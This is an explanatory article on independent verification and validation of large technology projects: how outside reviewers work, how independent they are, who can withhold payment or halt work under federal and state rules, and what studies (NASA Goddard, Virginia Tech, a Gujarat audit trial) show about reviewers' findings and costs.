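# Independent verification of complex technology projects and the power to halt them

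## What does an independent reviewer of a technology project do?

In independent verification and validation, or IV&V, people outside a technology project check the system while a contractor is still building it. Governments buy this service for large and risky systems, such as those that pay benefits, issue professional licences or control spacecraft. The reviewers read plans, watch tests and report what is wrong or about to go wrong. The people who receive the reports are usually free to ignore them, but under some contracts and laws a bad report holds up a payment or a launch. A few reviewing bodies can stop a project themselves.

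It matters whether reviewers achieve more when they have the power to halt a project, because failures are expensive. California suspended or terminated seven technology projects between 1994 and 2013 after spending almost $1 billion on them, according to the California State Auditor's *High Risk Update* (2015).

Outside evaluators have begun to examine the systems of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define these companies by the computing power they use and sometimes by revenue. Here too, it is often unclear whether an adverse finding can hold up a release or only informs the developer.

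### Verification, validation and project oversight

In *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes*, Easterbrook (1996) describes verification as checking whether developers are building the system correctly, and validation as checking whether they are building the correct system. A reviewer verifies the software by comparing it with the written specification, and validates the specification by comparing it with what users need.

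Suppose a state orders a licensing system for its professional boards, and the specification calls for one application, one fee and one decision per licence. The integrator (the main contractor that builds the system) delivers software that passes every test against the specification. But the nursing board lets new graduates work under a temporary permit while they wait for an exam result, and later turns the permit into a full licence without a second application. The system has nowhere to record a permit. It passes verification because it matches the specification, but it fails validation because it doesn't meet the board's needs. Such a mismatch is more likely when a system serves many boards, and California planned its BreEZe licensing system for 37 boards and similar bodies.

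Easterbrook considers verification relatively objective if the documents are precise enough, but validation can be very subjective because someone has to judge how well a system meets a real-world need. That probably makes validation harder to enforce, since a contract can more easily tie a payment to a failed test than to a reviewer's opinion that nurses will struggle with the software. Easterbrook also objects to the textbook habit of validating only at the start and end of a project, because users' needs change while the contractor builds.

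A project can also fail for reasons that reading the code would not reveal, such as nobody updating the schedule or the integrator moving its best people to another client. Independent project oversight is the outside review of how people manage the project, and California treats it as a separate job from IV&V. The state auditor compares the two as follows, using "sponsoring agency" for the government body that owns the project and will use the system.

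| | Independent project oversight | IV&V |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer examines | How the sponsoring agency runs the project: its processes, activities and performance | The system itself: specifications, development and implementation |
| Expertise | Project management, risk management, systems engineering | Engineering, software, hardware, system development |
| What the reviewer should catch | Management problems and risks that could bring higher costs, delay or missing functions | Technical or process faults, early enough to avoid the same results |
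| Usual provider in California | The state technology department | A private consultant |

Other states make this distinction less clearly. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Independent verification and validation (IV&V) guidelines for statement of work (SOW) content* (2009) include software architecture in the IV&V contractor's review, along with staff turnover and whether executives still support the project. The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Policy and Process* goes further and defines verification as a check that the project follows its own management plans, so a Maryland reviewer could complete a verification without examining the code. Readers therefore learn little from the fact that a project "had IV&V" unless they also know what the reviewers examined.

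### From missiles and the space shuttle to state government

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) developed in military and space software. Brosius's *Software Validation Study* describes work that the US Air Force commissioned in the early 1970s from Autonetics, a division of the aerospace company North American Rockwell. By 1993 most critical Department of Defense projects used IV&V, according to the National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter in the council's report on space shuttle software.

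NASA's IV&V programme grew out of the loss of the shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Software did not cause the accident, as Greg Blaney, then the programme's director, said on a NASA podcast. But according to Easterbrook, the presidential commission on the accident found too little independent oversight: managers had accepted risks under schedule pressure while the role of separate safety panels shrank. The National Research Council later warned in reports that NASA was repeating many of these mistakes in its software. Zelkowitz and Rus, in *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation*, date the start of IV&V on the shuttle's flight software to 1988. In 1993 NASA established a standing IV&V programme, now at Fairmont, West Virginia. NASA credits both the commission and the Council for the idea. Its *SWE-141*, a rule for its software engineers, now requires programme managers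 to arrange IV&V for every Category 1 project and some Category 2 projects.

Engineers wrote a common standard during the same years. IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, approved the first edition of IEEE 1012 in September 1986 (IEEE, 1986), and the US federal government adopted it for its own use. That edition covered plans for checking software. The current edition, published in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025), also covers whole systems and hardware.

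### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Zelkowitz and Rus use IEEE 1012's three measures of a reviewer's independence: technical, managerial and financial. The National Research Council explains what each involves. The 2012 edition of the standard defines IV&V in an annex labelled "informative", meaning that it is guidance and not a requirement (IEEE, 2012). That may be one reason agencies adapt the definition so freely.

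Technical independence means that the reviewers did not help build the system and form their own view of the problem. This guards against shared blind spots, since the person who wrote a requirement tends to read it the way they meant it. The Council applies the same reasoning to tools. If both teams use one simulator, a fault in it can hide the same error from both, so the reviewers should use their own simulator or run extra tests on the shared one.

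Managerial independence means that the reviewers answer to an organisation outside both the contractor and the office that runs the programme. They decide which parts of the system to examine, how and when to examine them, and which problems to raise. Without that freedom, a project manager can steer them away from the parts that have problems.

Financial independence means that someone outside the project controls the reviewers' budget. The project's managers then cannot cut the review's funding because they dislike its findings, or spend that money elsewhere when the project runs short.

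The US Navy came close to full independence on its Trident submarine programme, where one naval laboratory wrote software and a separate one checked it. Many arrangements are less independent in some respect. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director and not to the shuttle programme, but the programme provided part of its funding. The shuttle's IV&V contractors reported to NASA at the same level as the developers did. Specialists disagree about which kinds of independence that arrangement weakened. The Council describes reviewers who take both direction and funding from the organisation that directs the developers, whereas Zelkowitz and Rus consider only managerial independence weakened and financial independence intact.

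Maryland does not require financial independence. Its policy uses the term "contractual" independence, meaning that the reviewer's contract is separate from the builder's, and the agency under review pays the reviewer from project funds. The agency has less control than this might suggest, because the state technology department manages the reviewer's contract and can order a review that the agency does not want, but the review and the project still share a budget. Georgia limits the agency's influence in a different way. A firm that reviews a project there may not bid for any design, development or management work on it, so it has no larger contract to lose by annoying the agency.

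Independence also has disadvantages. Air Force representatives told the Council that the farther a review team was from the developers' daily work, the longer the developers waited for its findings. A team inside the contractor's organisation hears about problems sooner and already knows the system. But it also faces peer pressure, and may go along with a faulty group decision without noticing.

### One month of a reviewer's work

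A real example is one month of a project in Hawaii, where the state's Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs is replacing its business registration system. The department is the sponsoring agency, Pacxa is the integrator, and Public Consulting Group, a private firm, is the reviewer. The Hawaii Office of Enterprise Technology Services (2025), the state's technology department, receives the review reports and sends them to the legislature. Projects with federal money also involve the federal office that oversees the funding. Under Georgia's guidelines, the reviewer may have to send its results to that office and the state at the same time.

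In November 2025 the Hawaii project was on hold while the integrator negotiated a subcontractor's exit, so the reviewers had less to do than in most months. They attended risk meetings with the business registration staff and meetings of the project's leaders. They had no new progress figure to report, and they could not confirm the total budget because they had seen only some of the contracts.

Georgia requires the reviewer to check whether the schedule leaves enough time for testing and rework, and whether the agency's past estimates of time and cost proved accurate. The reviewer must also trace requirements from their source through design, code, testing and training to see whether any were dropped, review test plans, and observe testing directly where appropriate.

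Independent reviewers often do little testing themselves. Zelkowitz and Rus found that the space shuttle's IV&V team generally did not test the software and spent most of its effort evaluating the results of the developers' tests. Limits on money and staff also led the team to cut the number of software functions it reviewed from 15 in 1988 to six by 1992. The federal version of IV&V for state systems is even more limited. The Georgia Technology Authority describes it as periodic visits that provide a snapshot of the project without extensive testing, and compares it to a technology audit.

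Careful reading can nonetheless expose a fault before there is any code to test. Easterbrook describes reviewers checking the requirements for space station software that had to detect communication errors on the station's main data bus and choose a recovery action. The developers had written the conditions in long English sentences full of "and" and "or" that were very hard to interpret. The reviewers turned the sentences into a logic table, then converted the table into a formal model precise enough for a software tool to check. They used the tool to test whether any combination of conditions called for two different recovery actions, and whether every combination of failures called for at least one. A significant number of combinations called for two different actions, because the requirements didn't state that the software had to run its checks in the order listed.

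The reviewers recommended that the developers use tables for such requirements, but IV&V analysts do not hand over their own models to replace the developers' specification, because they would later be checking their own work. Reviewers and developers can also easily lose touch. Partway through the analysis, the reviewers discovered that the developers were substantially rewriting that section and postponed the rest of their work until the new version arrived.

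The reviewers then grade their findings. Public Consulting Group assigns a high rating where a major disruption is likely and the consequences would be unacceptable, a medium rating for moderate impact, and a low rating for slight impact. In November it gave a high rating to the project's failure to learn from its earlier phases, which was causing the team to run into the same problems again. The shuttle reviewers used five grades, ranging from faults that could cause loss of control or an explosion to minor issues such as a badly chosen variable name. Only about twenty of the roughly 780 issues they logged between 1988 and mid-1999 fell into the top two grades, so the number of findings alone is a poor guide to how much danger a project is in.

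Others usually see the report before it goes out. Public Consulting Group checks the facts in its reports with the state and the integrator. In Maryland, the technology department reviews the draft and works with the reviewer to complete it, then hears the final presentation before the agency's project team does. Such checks can catch factual errors that would discredit an otherwise sound report, but they also give an interested party a chance to soften the wording. To address this, Georgia's guidelines require that the reviewer be able to send findings to state and federal managers without prior approval from the development group. The National Research Council recommends presenting findings to the developers and management at the same time.

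States differ even more over who may read the finished report. Hawaii's chief information officer must send each one to the legislature within ten days of receiving it, and the public can read it online. Maryland shares its reports only with the agency concerned, whose senior managers may request a copy on a need-to-know basis.

### Reporting, trigger and deciding roles

Hawaii's reviewer may describe a problem and recommend a remedy, but nobody is required to act. The ten-day rule requires only that the report be passed on. In the November report, the reviewers repeated their concern about moving old data and documents into the new system. They recommended that the integrator hire a specialist, plan the work in detail, and test the method on a small scale first. They marked all three recommendations "not started". The pause in the project may partly explain the lack of progress, but the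 reviewers could do little except list the recommendations again in December.

In a trigger role, the reviewer's finding is a legal or contractual condition for the next payment, phase, licence or launch, or it obliges another body to act. The IV&V team for the Shuttle software had something close to this role. Towards the end of each release, it reviewed the recorded faults and requested changes, and certified that the developers had properly made and tested the corrections and that no safety issue remained open. The software then went forward for approval to fly. If managers could waive the certificate and fly anyway, it was only a stronger kind of report.

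A reviewer with a deciding role can withhold payment or stop the work. California's Department of Technology, which independently oversees the state's larger projects, has legal authority to suspend or terminate them. A problem has to pass through several levels of management before it reaches someone who can use that authority. An analyst first records the problem in a report, which goes to the analyst's manager and the leaders of the sponsoring agency. If the agency does not deal with it in time, the analyst and manager take it to a deputy director, who can press the agency's leadership. If that fails, the analyst writes a briefing for the state's chief information officer, who can order remedial measures or halt the project.

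## Who can withhold payment or stop the work?

A government that doubts its integrator's work can take several measures, including ending the project, as California's chief information officer can do. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe. Where a measure depends on a contract, the table follows US federal practice; state contracts often contain similar terms under other names. A deliverable is a piece of work, such as a design document or a tested module, that the integrator hands over for acceptance.

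| Measure | Who holds it | What they must show | Cost to the government if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a deliverable | The official who manages the contract | The work fails the contract's acceptance criteria | The price of the work, perhaps with interest and compensation for delay |
| Keep a holdback | The same official, if the contract provides for one | Nothing, until the integrator meets the condition for release | Usually interest on a late payment |
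| Issue a cure notice (a formal warning to fix a failure by a deadline) | The same official | A specific failure to perform or make progress | Little directly, but a vague notice can undermine a later termination |
| Order work stopped | The same official | No fault, under the standard federal clause | The extra cost and time that the stoppage caused |
| Suspend the project | A state technology department, where the law allows it | Whatever that law demands; California's sets no test | Idle staff, delay and the integrator's claims |
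| Terminate the contract | The official who manages the contract | A failure to perform, unless the government ends it for its own convenience | Payment for work done and for winding up |
| Refuse further budget | The legislature | Nothing | The money already spent on an unfinished system, plus the cost of closing contracts |

An official's power to reject work depends on the acceptance criteria the agency wrote into the contract. If the criteria require every fee calculation to match a published schedule, the official can reject software that gets one wrong. If they require only that users find the software satisfactory, the integrator can dispute almost any rejection.

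A federal cure notice normally gives the contractor at least ten days to fix the failure. If the contractor doesn't fix it, the official may terminate the contract for default and charge the contractor the extra cost of a replacement. If a court or appeals board later decides that the contractor was not in default, the contract ends as if the government had terminated it for convenience. The government then pays for the completed work and the winding up, but not for the profit the contractor expected on the rest.

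In June 2026 the council that writes the federal purchasing rules proposed giving contractors 90 days, instead of one year, to submit a settlement proposal after the government terminates a contract for convenience, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

### How a stop-work order runs

Federal contracts often include clause 52.242-15, *Stop-Work Order* (2026), of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. Under the clause, only the contracting officer, who has authority to sign and manage the contract, can give the order. The officer may stop all or part of the work at any time, for up to 90 days or longer if the contractor agrees. The contractor must comply at once and keep its costs down during the stoppage.

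Before the period ends, the officer must cancel the order or terminate the work it covers. Otherwise, the contractor must resume work. A reviewer whose report prompted the order therefore has about three months to help officials determine whether the problem is fixable. An agency can set a shorter period in the contract.

The officer can stop the work without proving a fault, but the government may have to pay for the stoppage even if the officer's concern was justified. When work resumes, the contractor normally has 30 days to claim more money or time if the order raised its costs or delayed it. Even if the government later terminates the contract for default, it must allow the contractor the reasonable costs that resulted from the order.

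Suppose an integrator has 100 people on a project, each costing $20,000 a month, and cannot move them to other work. A three-month stoppage costs it $6 million, and it will probably ask the government for most of that.

The two sides may also disagree about which costs the stoppage caused. Inside Government Contracts' *Stop Work Means Stop Work Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes a dispute involving Wolverine Tube, a manufacturer that had bought far more production material than it needed to test its first units. The board deciding the case needed a fuller hearing to determine whether those purchases belonged to the contract. It also applied the stop-work order as written, even though the agency later wished it had worded the order differently.

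When a state technology department suspends a project, its order usually applies to the sponsoring agency, not the integrator. The agency then has to stop the integrator under the contract between them. If that contract has no stop-work clause, the state may have to keep paying the integrator's team after telling it to stop work.

### What a refused deliverable puts at stake

In a hypothetical $100 million contract, ten deliverables are worth $10 million each. The agency holds back 15% of each payment until it accepts the whole system, so it pays $8.5 million when it accepts a deliverable and retains $1.5 million.

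After five acceptances, the agency has paid $42.5 million and holds $7.5 million. If it refuses the sixth deliverable, it does not pay the integrator $8.5 million for that work or add $1.5 million to the holdback. It also continues to hold the $7.5 million from earlier deliverables, because the integrator cannot finish the system without fixing the sixth. The integrator therefore has $17.5 million at stake.

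The amount at stake rises by $1.5 million with each deliverable, from $10 million at the first to $23.5 million at the tenth. Without a holdback, it would be $10 million every time. So the holdback is most useful late in the project, when the agency has also spent the most and may be least willing to stop.

The amount an agency can withhold also depends on whether the reviewer reports a defect before the agency accepts the work. Suppose the fifth deliverable is defective. If the report arrives before acceptance, the agency can refuse the deliverable and withhold its $10 million price plus $6 million in earlier holdbacks, for a total of $16 million. If the report arrives a week after the agency has accepted and paid, the agency has only the $7.5 million holdback left to withhold. A federal agency usually can't reject work it has already accepted, unless the defect was hidden or the contractor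 committed fraud.

These figures also assume that the deliverables are worth what the agency pays for them. If the first five are plans and designs, the agency could spend $42.5 million and own no working software. The integrator may then decide that repairing the sixth deliverable would cost more than it would lose by walking away, though it would also have to consider damages for default and its chances of winning other government work.

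The agency's position is much weaker if it pays monthly for the integrator's labour with no holdback. Once it has paid $50 million in invoices, it has no money left to withhold for that work. It can still question the next invoice or stop ordering more hours. But the invoice is for hours worked, so a reviewer's finding that the software fails its tests may not justify refusing payment.

Federal agencies may use such contracts less in the future. ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) reports that a September 2026 proposal would make fixed-price contracts the default and require officials to justify any other kind. A fixed price makes it easier to link payment to finished work, but the agency still has to write acceptance criteria that the integrator's work could fail.

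### Why a reviewing contractor seldom holds these powers

Federal agencies may not hire a contractor to make decisions that the rules reserve for officials. *Inherently Governmental Functions* (2026), subpart 7.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, lists examples. Only officials may accept or reject a contractor's products, act on an evaluation of its performance, order changes to its contract or terminate it. With narrow exceptions, only officials may pay out public money.

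The same subpart generally allows a contractor to evaluate another contractor's performance, carry out inspections and examine routine invoices. A hired reviewer may therefore watch a test fail and recommend that the agency reject the software, but an official has to decide.

Under the subpart, permitted work can also come close to a reserved function because of how the contractor does it or how the agency manages it. Before an agency buys a service, an official must confirm in writing that the work includes no reserved function. The official must consider how much the arrangement would limit the discretion of the people who use the contractor's work. A contract that required an official to withhold payment whenever the reviewer objected might fail this test, while one that only required the official to read the review before deciding would probably pass. Federal agencies therefore have less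 room to let a private reviewer's objection trigger action automatically than the list of permitted services might suggest.

These rules are under revision, but the limits on contractors have changed little so far. The version of subpart 7.5 in force since 13 March 2026 contains the lists described above. However, Wiley reports that virtually all agencies have adopted model text that the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, began issuing in 2025. The model text in *FAR Overhaul*, Part 7, still reserves acceptance, rejection and termination for officials.

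Its companion, *FAR Overhaul*, Part 37, requires special oversight of contractors whose reports can influence government decisions. Agencies must assign enough qualified employees to supervise them, and the contractors' documents must show who produced them. Agencies also may not use advisory services contracts to buy decisions for which their officials are directly responsible.

In June 2026 the council proposed to make the new text permanent and to move the policy on reserved functions from subpart 7.5 to subpart 37.3. *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), the council's notice, describes the changes to Part 37 as reorganisation and simplification that leave the substance of the policy unchanged. The council published a second group of proposals on 18 September and planned a final group for later in the year, according to Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026).

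Federal purchasing rules don't govern states' own contracts, so a state could give its reviewer more power. But the reviewer normally has a contract with the agency or the state technology department and none with the integrator, so the integrator has no legal duty to obey the reviewer. If a reviewer told the integrator's programmers to stop and they did, the integrator might bill the agency for the lost time. An agency that would have to pay for a mistaken order has good reason to keep the decision for itself.

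A state can still give the reviewer influence over payment through the integrator's contract, which could make payment due only after the reviewer certifies the deliverable. The agency would still pay, but the integrator would have agreed in advance that an adverse finding delays payment.

### When a state project must have a reviewer

The federal government pays part of the cost of many state benefit systems and can require IV&V as a condition of its support. The regulation *Independent Verification and Validation* (45 CFR 95.626) sets out when the Department of Health and Human Services may do so. The 2010 rule covers projects for which states submit an advance planning document, the plan that supports a request for federal money.

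Any one of eight conditions is enough:

- The project may miss a legal deadline for automating a programme.
- It may miss a critical milestone.
- It appears to need a complete redesign or a fresh start.
- The state is building it under certain waivers of the Social Security Act.
- It is at risk of failure, major delay or a cost overrun.
- The state has not filed its planning updates or other required documents fully and on time.
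- The state's purchasing policies put the project at risk, for instance because it repeatedly avoids competition.
- The state has not adequately involved the offices that run the programme.

Under the rule, federal officials "may" require IV&V if a project meets one of several conditions, but they don't have to. Most of these conditions are signs of trouble, so a reviewer hired under the rule may arrive after the state has made its most expensive decisions.

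The reviewer must be independent of the state unless the department grants an exception. The department must approve the reviewer's contract in writing, and the contract must name the key people who will do the work. This makes it harder for a firm to win the job with experienced staff and then send beginners. The reviewer examines both the state's and the integrator's management and reports its findings simultaneously to the state and to the federal agencies that required the review. It can only make recommendations, so any pressure has to come from the federal agencies, which control part of the money.

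Arizona requires an independent third party to review any technology project over $5 million, according to the Arizona Department of Administration's *Oversight Audit* (2024). The reviewer considers the project's technology, scope, cost, timetable and feasibility. Quarterly reports go to the state's Information Technology Authorization Committee and the legislature's budget committee.

Kansas sets its threshold at $10 million. The Kansas Information Technology Executive Council's *Oversight of Information Technology Projects* (2023) allows the chief information technology officer of the relevant branch of government to exempt a project after consulting the agency's head. The officer must report the exemption to a legislative committee at its next meeting, but the policy gives legislators no vote on it. The reviewer sends each assessment simultaneously to the project's sponsor and manager,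 the agency's head, the branch's technology officer and the state's technology office. The agency's head must make sure that staff comply with appropriate requests from the reviewer, but the policy doesn't require anyone to act on the findings.

Warning signs that prompt Maryland officials to consider a review include a project cost of $10 million, a delay of more than three months, a cost overrun above 10 to 15 per cent, and repeated failure to deal with known risks. The Maryland Department of Information Technology generally excludes projects that cost less than $1 million or last less than a full fiscal year. It considers a review that continues throughout the work for risky projects that cost more than $100 million.

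In Arizona, a $7 million project would therefore need a reviewer. In Kansas it would fall below the threshold, although the technology officer could still recommend IV&V. In Maryland the requirement would depend on whether officials saw other warning signs. A fixed threshold is harder for a reluctant agency to dispute, but it can miss a cheap project that is failing.

After a review, Maryland's technology department can order a corrective action plan and extend the reviewer's contract so that the same firm helps develop and supervise the plan. The project keeps a reviewer who already knows its problems. But a firm can then earn more work by finding serious faults, which gives the agency an easy reason to question the firm's report.

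A power to halt work may also go unused. Arizona's technology office monitors projects that cost more than $25,000, and state law and rules allow spending to be temporarily suspended. The state's Auditor General found that the office had not acted to suspend any projects. The office had also not consistently collected or read status reports, so it would often have lacked the evidence to justify a suspension. By February 2024 it had drafted a process for recommending that failing projects be suspended, but officials were still discussing the consequences of using it.

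California's Department of Technology has much stronger powers under section 11546 of the state's Government Code. The department can order an independent assessment and make the sponsoring agency pay for it, though the section doesn't set a cost above which a project must have IV&V. It can also demand a recovery plan, extra reports or outside experts. An agency needs the department's approval to buy oversight services for a project, which makes it harder for the agency to choose a friendly reviewer.

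The department can require its approval before an agency starts any step in the project's schedule. It could therefore let design continue while holding back testing or launch, without suspending the whole project. If it suspends, reinstates or terminates a project, it must notify the Joint Legislative Budget Committee within 30 days, but the section doesn't require the committee's consent.

Other penalties in the section apply to the agency. The department can refuse to approve future projects until the agency corrects its failures, and can reduce or remove the agency's authority to start projects or buy technology. A manager who might gamble on one late project could take a threat to all the agency's future projects more seriously.

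The department's control has two gaps. The legislature still funds projects through the annual budget, so it can deny money to a project the department supports or keep money available for one the department doubts. The section also lets the department delegate any of these powers to another agency if it is satisfied with that agency's record of managing and overseeing projects. An agency with a good record could therefore gain the power to suspend its own project.

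## How reliable are an independent reviewer's findings?

Officials who can suspend a project usually depend on a reviewer to tell them what is wrong with it, so even a well-drafted stop-work clause is little help if the reviewer's findings are wrong or incomplete. The reviewer may miss a serious fault, report one that doesn't exist, or leave out a known fault because whoever pays for the report doesn't want it included.

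Few studies have compared projects with and without independent reviewers. Two small software studies did, and their results differ on whether independent verification and validation (IV&V) repays its cost. The best evidence on reviewers' honesty comes from a large randomised trial of pollution auditors in India.

### What reviewers find, and how early

Between 1979 and 1981, the Software Engineering Laboratory at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tried independent verification and validation (IV&V) on two projects that built ground software to operate satellites. Page's *Methodology Evaluation* compares them with two similar projects that the same contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation, had finished in 1979 without IV&V.

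Projects of this kind were small, averaging eight staff-years (one staff-year is one person's work for a year) and 57,000 lines of new code. The review team averaged about one full-time person, and its work added 16 to 18% to the development effort. The reviewers checked the requirements and design, ran their own system tests, and reported everything they found without fixing any of it. They worked for Computer Sciences Corporation, as did Page. They came from a different part of the company than the developers but were not independent of it.

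Page expected IV&V to save money by exposing errors sooner. A designer who misreads a requirement may only have to correct the design document if someone notices at once, but if the error is found after the satellite is in orbit, programmers may have to change the design, the code and the tests. Page used a rule of thumb that the cost of fixing an error roughly doubles with each phase, so a requirements error could cost 16 to 32 times as much to fix once the system is in operation.

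Page judged the projects on seven measures. Several refer to acceptance testing, the last round of tests before the customer takes over the system.

| What Page measured | What would count as success | Result with IV&V |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements errors, as a share of all errors recorded from coding to acceptance | Half the earlier projects' share | 84 to 90% lower |
| Design errors involving several parts of the software, as a share of all design errors | Half the earlier share | 26% and 23%, against 23% and 18% before |
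| Relative cost of fixing an error after acceptance testing began | 20 to 25% lower | No real change |
| Share of development cost spent on system and acceptance testing | Less than before, and ideally below the usual 29% | 26.6% and 31.1%, both less than before |
| Share of errors found after acceptance testing began | Half the earlier share | 15.6% and 17.5%, against 18.2% and 23.0% before |
| Errors per thousand lines in operation | Below the usual 0.5 to 0.6 | Both projects above it |
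| Development cost per thousand lines, without the reviewers | No more than the usual 1.7 staff-months | 2.2 staff-months |

The reviewers probably helped with requirements. The share of requirements errors could also have fallen because other errors became more common, but the total would have had to grow about sixfold to produce a drop this large. The evidence is indirect, however, because the laboratory kept no formal record of errors during the design phase. Page saw how few requirements errors turned up later and inferred that the reviewers had caught them early. The same pattern would have appeared if the two projects had started with clearer requirements.

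The reviewers made little difference to other errors. Page had expected them to catch design errors that spread across several parts of the software, because people look hardest at the connections between parts in design reviews. These errors made up at least as large a share of all errors as before, and the finished software was no more reliable. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, the laboratory's paper on the trial, likewise concludes that IV&V neither helped the overall process nor improved the product in these cases.

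An experiment at Virginia Tech in autumn 1995 had a much more favourable result. *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) describes two groups that designed, coded and tested software from identical requirements. Only one had an independent verification and validation team, which used a modified version of an Army review method (Arthur and Groener, 1997, *An Assessment of SEES Based on Operational Experiences*). *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) reports that the group with reviewers found errors a full phase earlier and needed half the effort to remove them. Its software was also substantially more robust, according to *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998).

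This evidence is thin because the experiment compared only two groups. If the group with reviewers happened to include the best programmer, that alone might have produced the difference. The researchers tested their results for statistical significance, but all the faults they counted came from those two groups. The university's own account, *A Study and Project-Based Evaluation of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES)* (1997), calls the work a "quasi-experiment", a comparison that lacks some of the controls of a true experiment. *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996) appears to describe the same two groups, so it should not count as a second study.

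Both sets of researchers found outside reviewers good at catching unclear requirements. This fits Easterbrook's space station example, in which reviewers found conflicting recovery actions by working through the written requirements. An official can check this kind of finding fairly easily by reading the two conflicting requirements.

Neither study shows how often reviewers raise false alarms. None of Page's seven measures counts reports that turned out to be wrong, and the benefits Arthur and Nance list all concern real faults. A reviewer who objected to everything would miss very few faults, but an official could not sensibly stop work on their word. The researchers also didn't vary what the reviewers could do about a fault, so the results can't show whether a power to halt would have led to better software.

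### Whether the findings repay the cost

Page's two reviewed projects cost about 85% more per line of code than the two earlier ones, partly because the earlier projects were unusually cheap. Including the reviewers' work, the reviewed projects cost roughly 50% more than the average project of the same kind.

More than half of that increase came from the developers, who needed about 30% more effort than average for each line of code. Page had expected dealing with the reviewers to add 10%, and attributed the rest partly to other problems on the projects. The developers already shared their computers with satellite operations and lost an estimated 20 to 40% of their booked machine time to breakdowns and delayed launches. The reviewers faced the same shortages, so the manager of both teams had twice as many complaints and scheduling conflicts to settle. This was also the laboratory's first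 attempt at IV&V, and Page admits to many mistakes.

Arthur and Nance are much more optimistic, though they openly advocate IV&V and take their cost figures from other people's work. They cite Lewis's estimate that IV&V adds 10 to 18% to development costs, and a 1981 study in which Radatz found that the savings depend heavily on when the reviewers start. The project recovers 92 to 180% of what it spends on the reviewers if they start with the requirements, but only 20 to 28% if they start when coding begins.

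According to Radatz's figures, a state that spends $10 million on reviewers from the beginning would save between $9.2 million and $18 million. Hiring them for the same price at the start of coding would save less than $3 million. Reviewers hired under the federal rule on state benefit systems may arrive too late for most of this saving. But these estimates include only the savings from cheaper repairs, and a late reviewer who persuades officials to abandon a hopeless project could save far more.

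The size of a project may explain some of the disagreement about cost. A reviewer has to learn the system and question the developers on a project of any size, and that work takes a larger share of a small project's budget. Lewis expects the cost of IV&V to fall towards 10% of development costs as projects grow. Page expected IV&V to become worthwhile for ground software when a project reached 10 to 12 staff-years, a little above the laboratory's average of eight.

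The value of IV&V also depends on how much damage a failure would do. Engineers can often repair ground software and carry on, but a fault in a spacecraft's onboard software may end the mission. Page therefore expected IV&V to be worthwhile for flight software projects as small as five or six staff-years.

Size and criticality probably don't explain the whole disagreement, because an experiment in a university department is unlikely to have involved a large or critical system either. The researchers also measured different things. The Virginia Tech group measured the effort of removing faults, while Page measured the cost of the whole project, including the time developers spent on the review, so a review could halve the effort of removing faults and still make the project more expensive.

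NASA chooses projects for IV&V by how likely they are to fail and how serious the failure would be, according to SpaceRef's *NASA OIG*, a summary of a report by the agency's inspector general. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it makes the benefits hard to measure because the reviewed projects are riskier from the start and could go worse than others even if the reviewers did excellent work. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) reaffirm the value of IV&V for the space shuttle's software, but they had no shuttle software developed without IV&V for comparison. They also found that some of the usual measures of finding and fixing defects didn't suit software that went through many releases.

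NASA has claimed that independent verification and validation (IV&V) saved it $1.6 billion. According to *Rocket science and big money*, a critique on the website LessWrong, NASA reached this figure by multiplying the $19 million it spent on IV&V staff in 2006 by 83, its assumed return on each dollar. By that method, spending twice as much would have doubled the claimed saving, whatever the reviewers found.

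The ratio depends on the assumption that bugs cost more to fix later, as *Rocket science and big money* explains. To calculate a saving, someone must also guess when the developers would have found each error without help. Suppose a reviewer finds a requirements error that costs $1,000 to fix immediately. By Page's rule of thumb, fixing it once the system is in operation would cost $16,000 to $32,000, so the reviewer appears to have saved at least $15,000. But if the developers' own system tests would have caught the error, fixing it then would have cost $4,000 to $8,000, and the saving could be as little as $3,000.

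Published estimates of the return on independent verification vary. According to slides by the consultancy Dulos, a 2008 NASA study found returns between 1.5 and 12 and could not identify a common method of calculating them.

Page's data support only part of the reasoning behind such estimates. In all four projects, an error cost four to six times as much to fix after acceptance testing began as before it, although errors found that late may simply be harder to fix. But the reviewers only slightly increased the share of errors found before testing began, so the projects missed most of the expected saving.

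### Auditors chosen and paid by the factories they check

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories with a high potential to pollute must have an outside environmental audit every year. The state's High Court introduced the system in 1996 and let the factories hire and pay the auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

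The court tried to limit the conflict of interest. The board can withdraw an auditor's certificate for a false report, and a firm may audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, then roughly $480. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors probably skipped many of the measurements. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and did little more than formally review them. Industry representatives asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board did not follow them up.

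Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to run an experiment on all 473 factories subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Most of the factories were textile plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool, a flat fee high enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers call these repeats "backchecks".

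In the second year, auditors' pay from the pool also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

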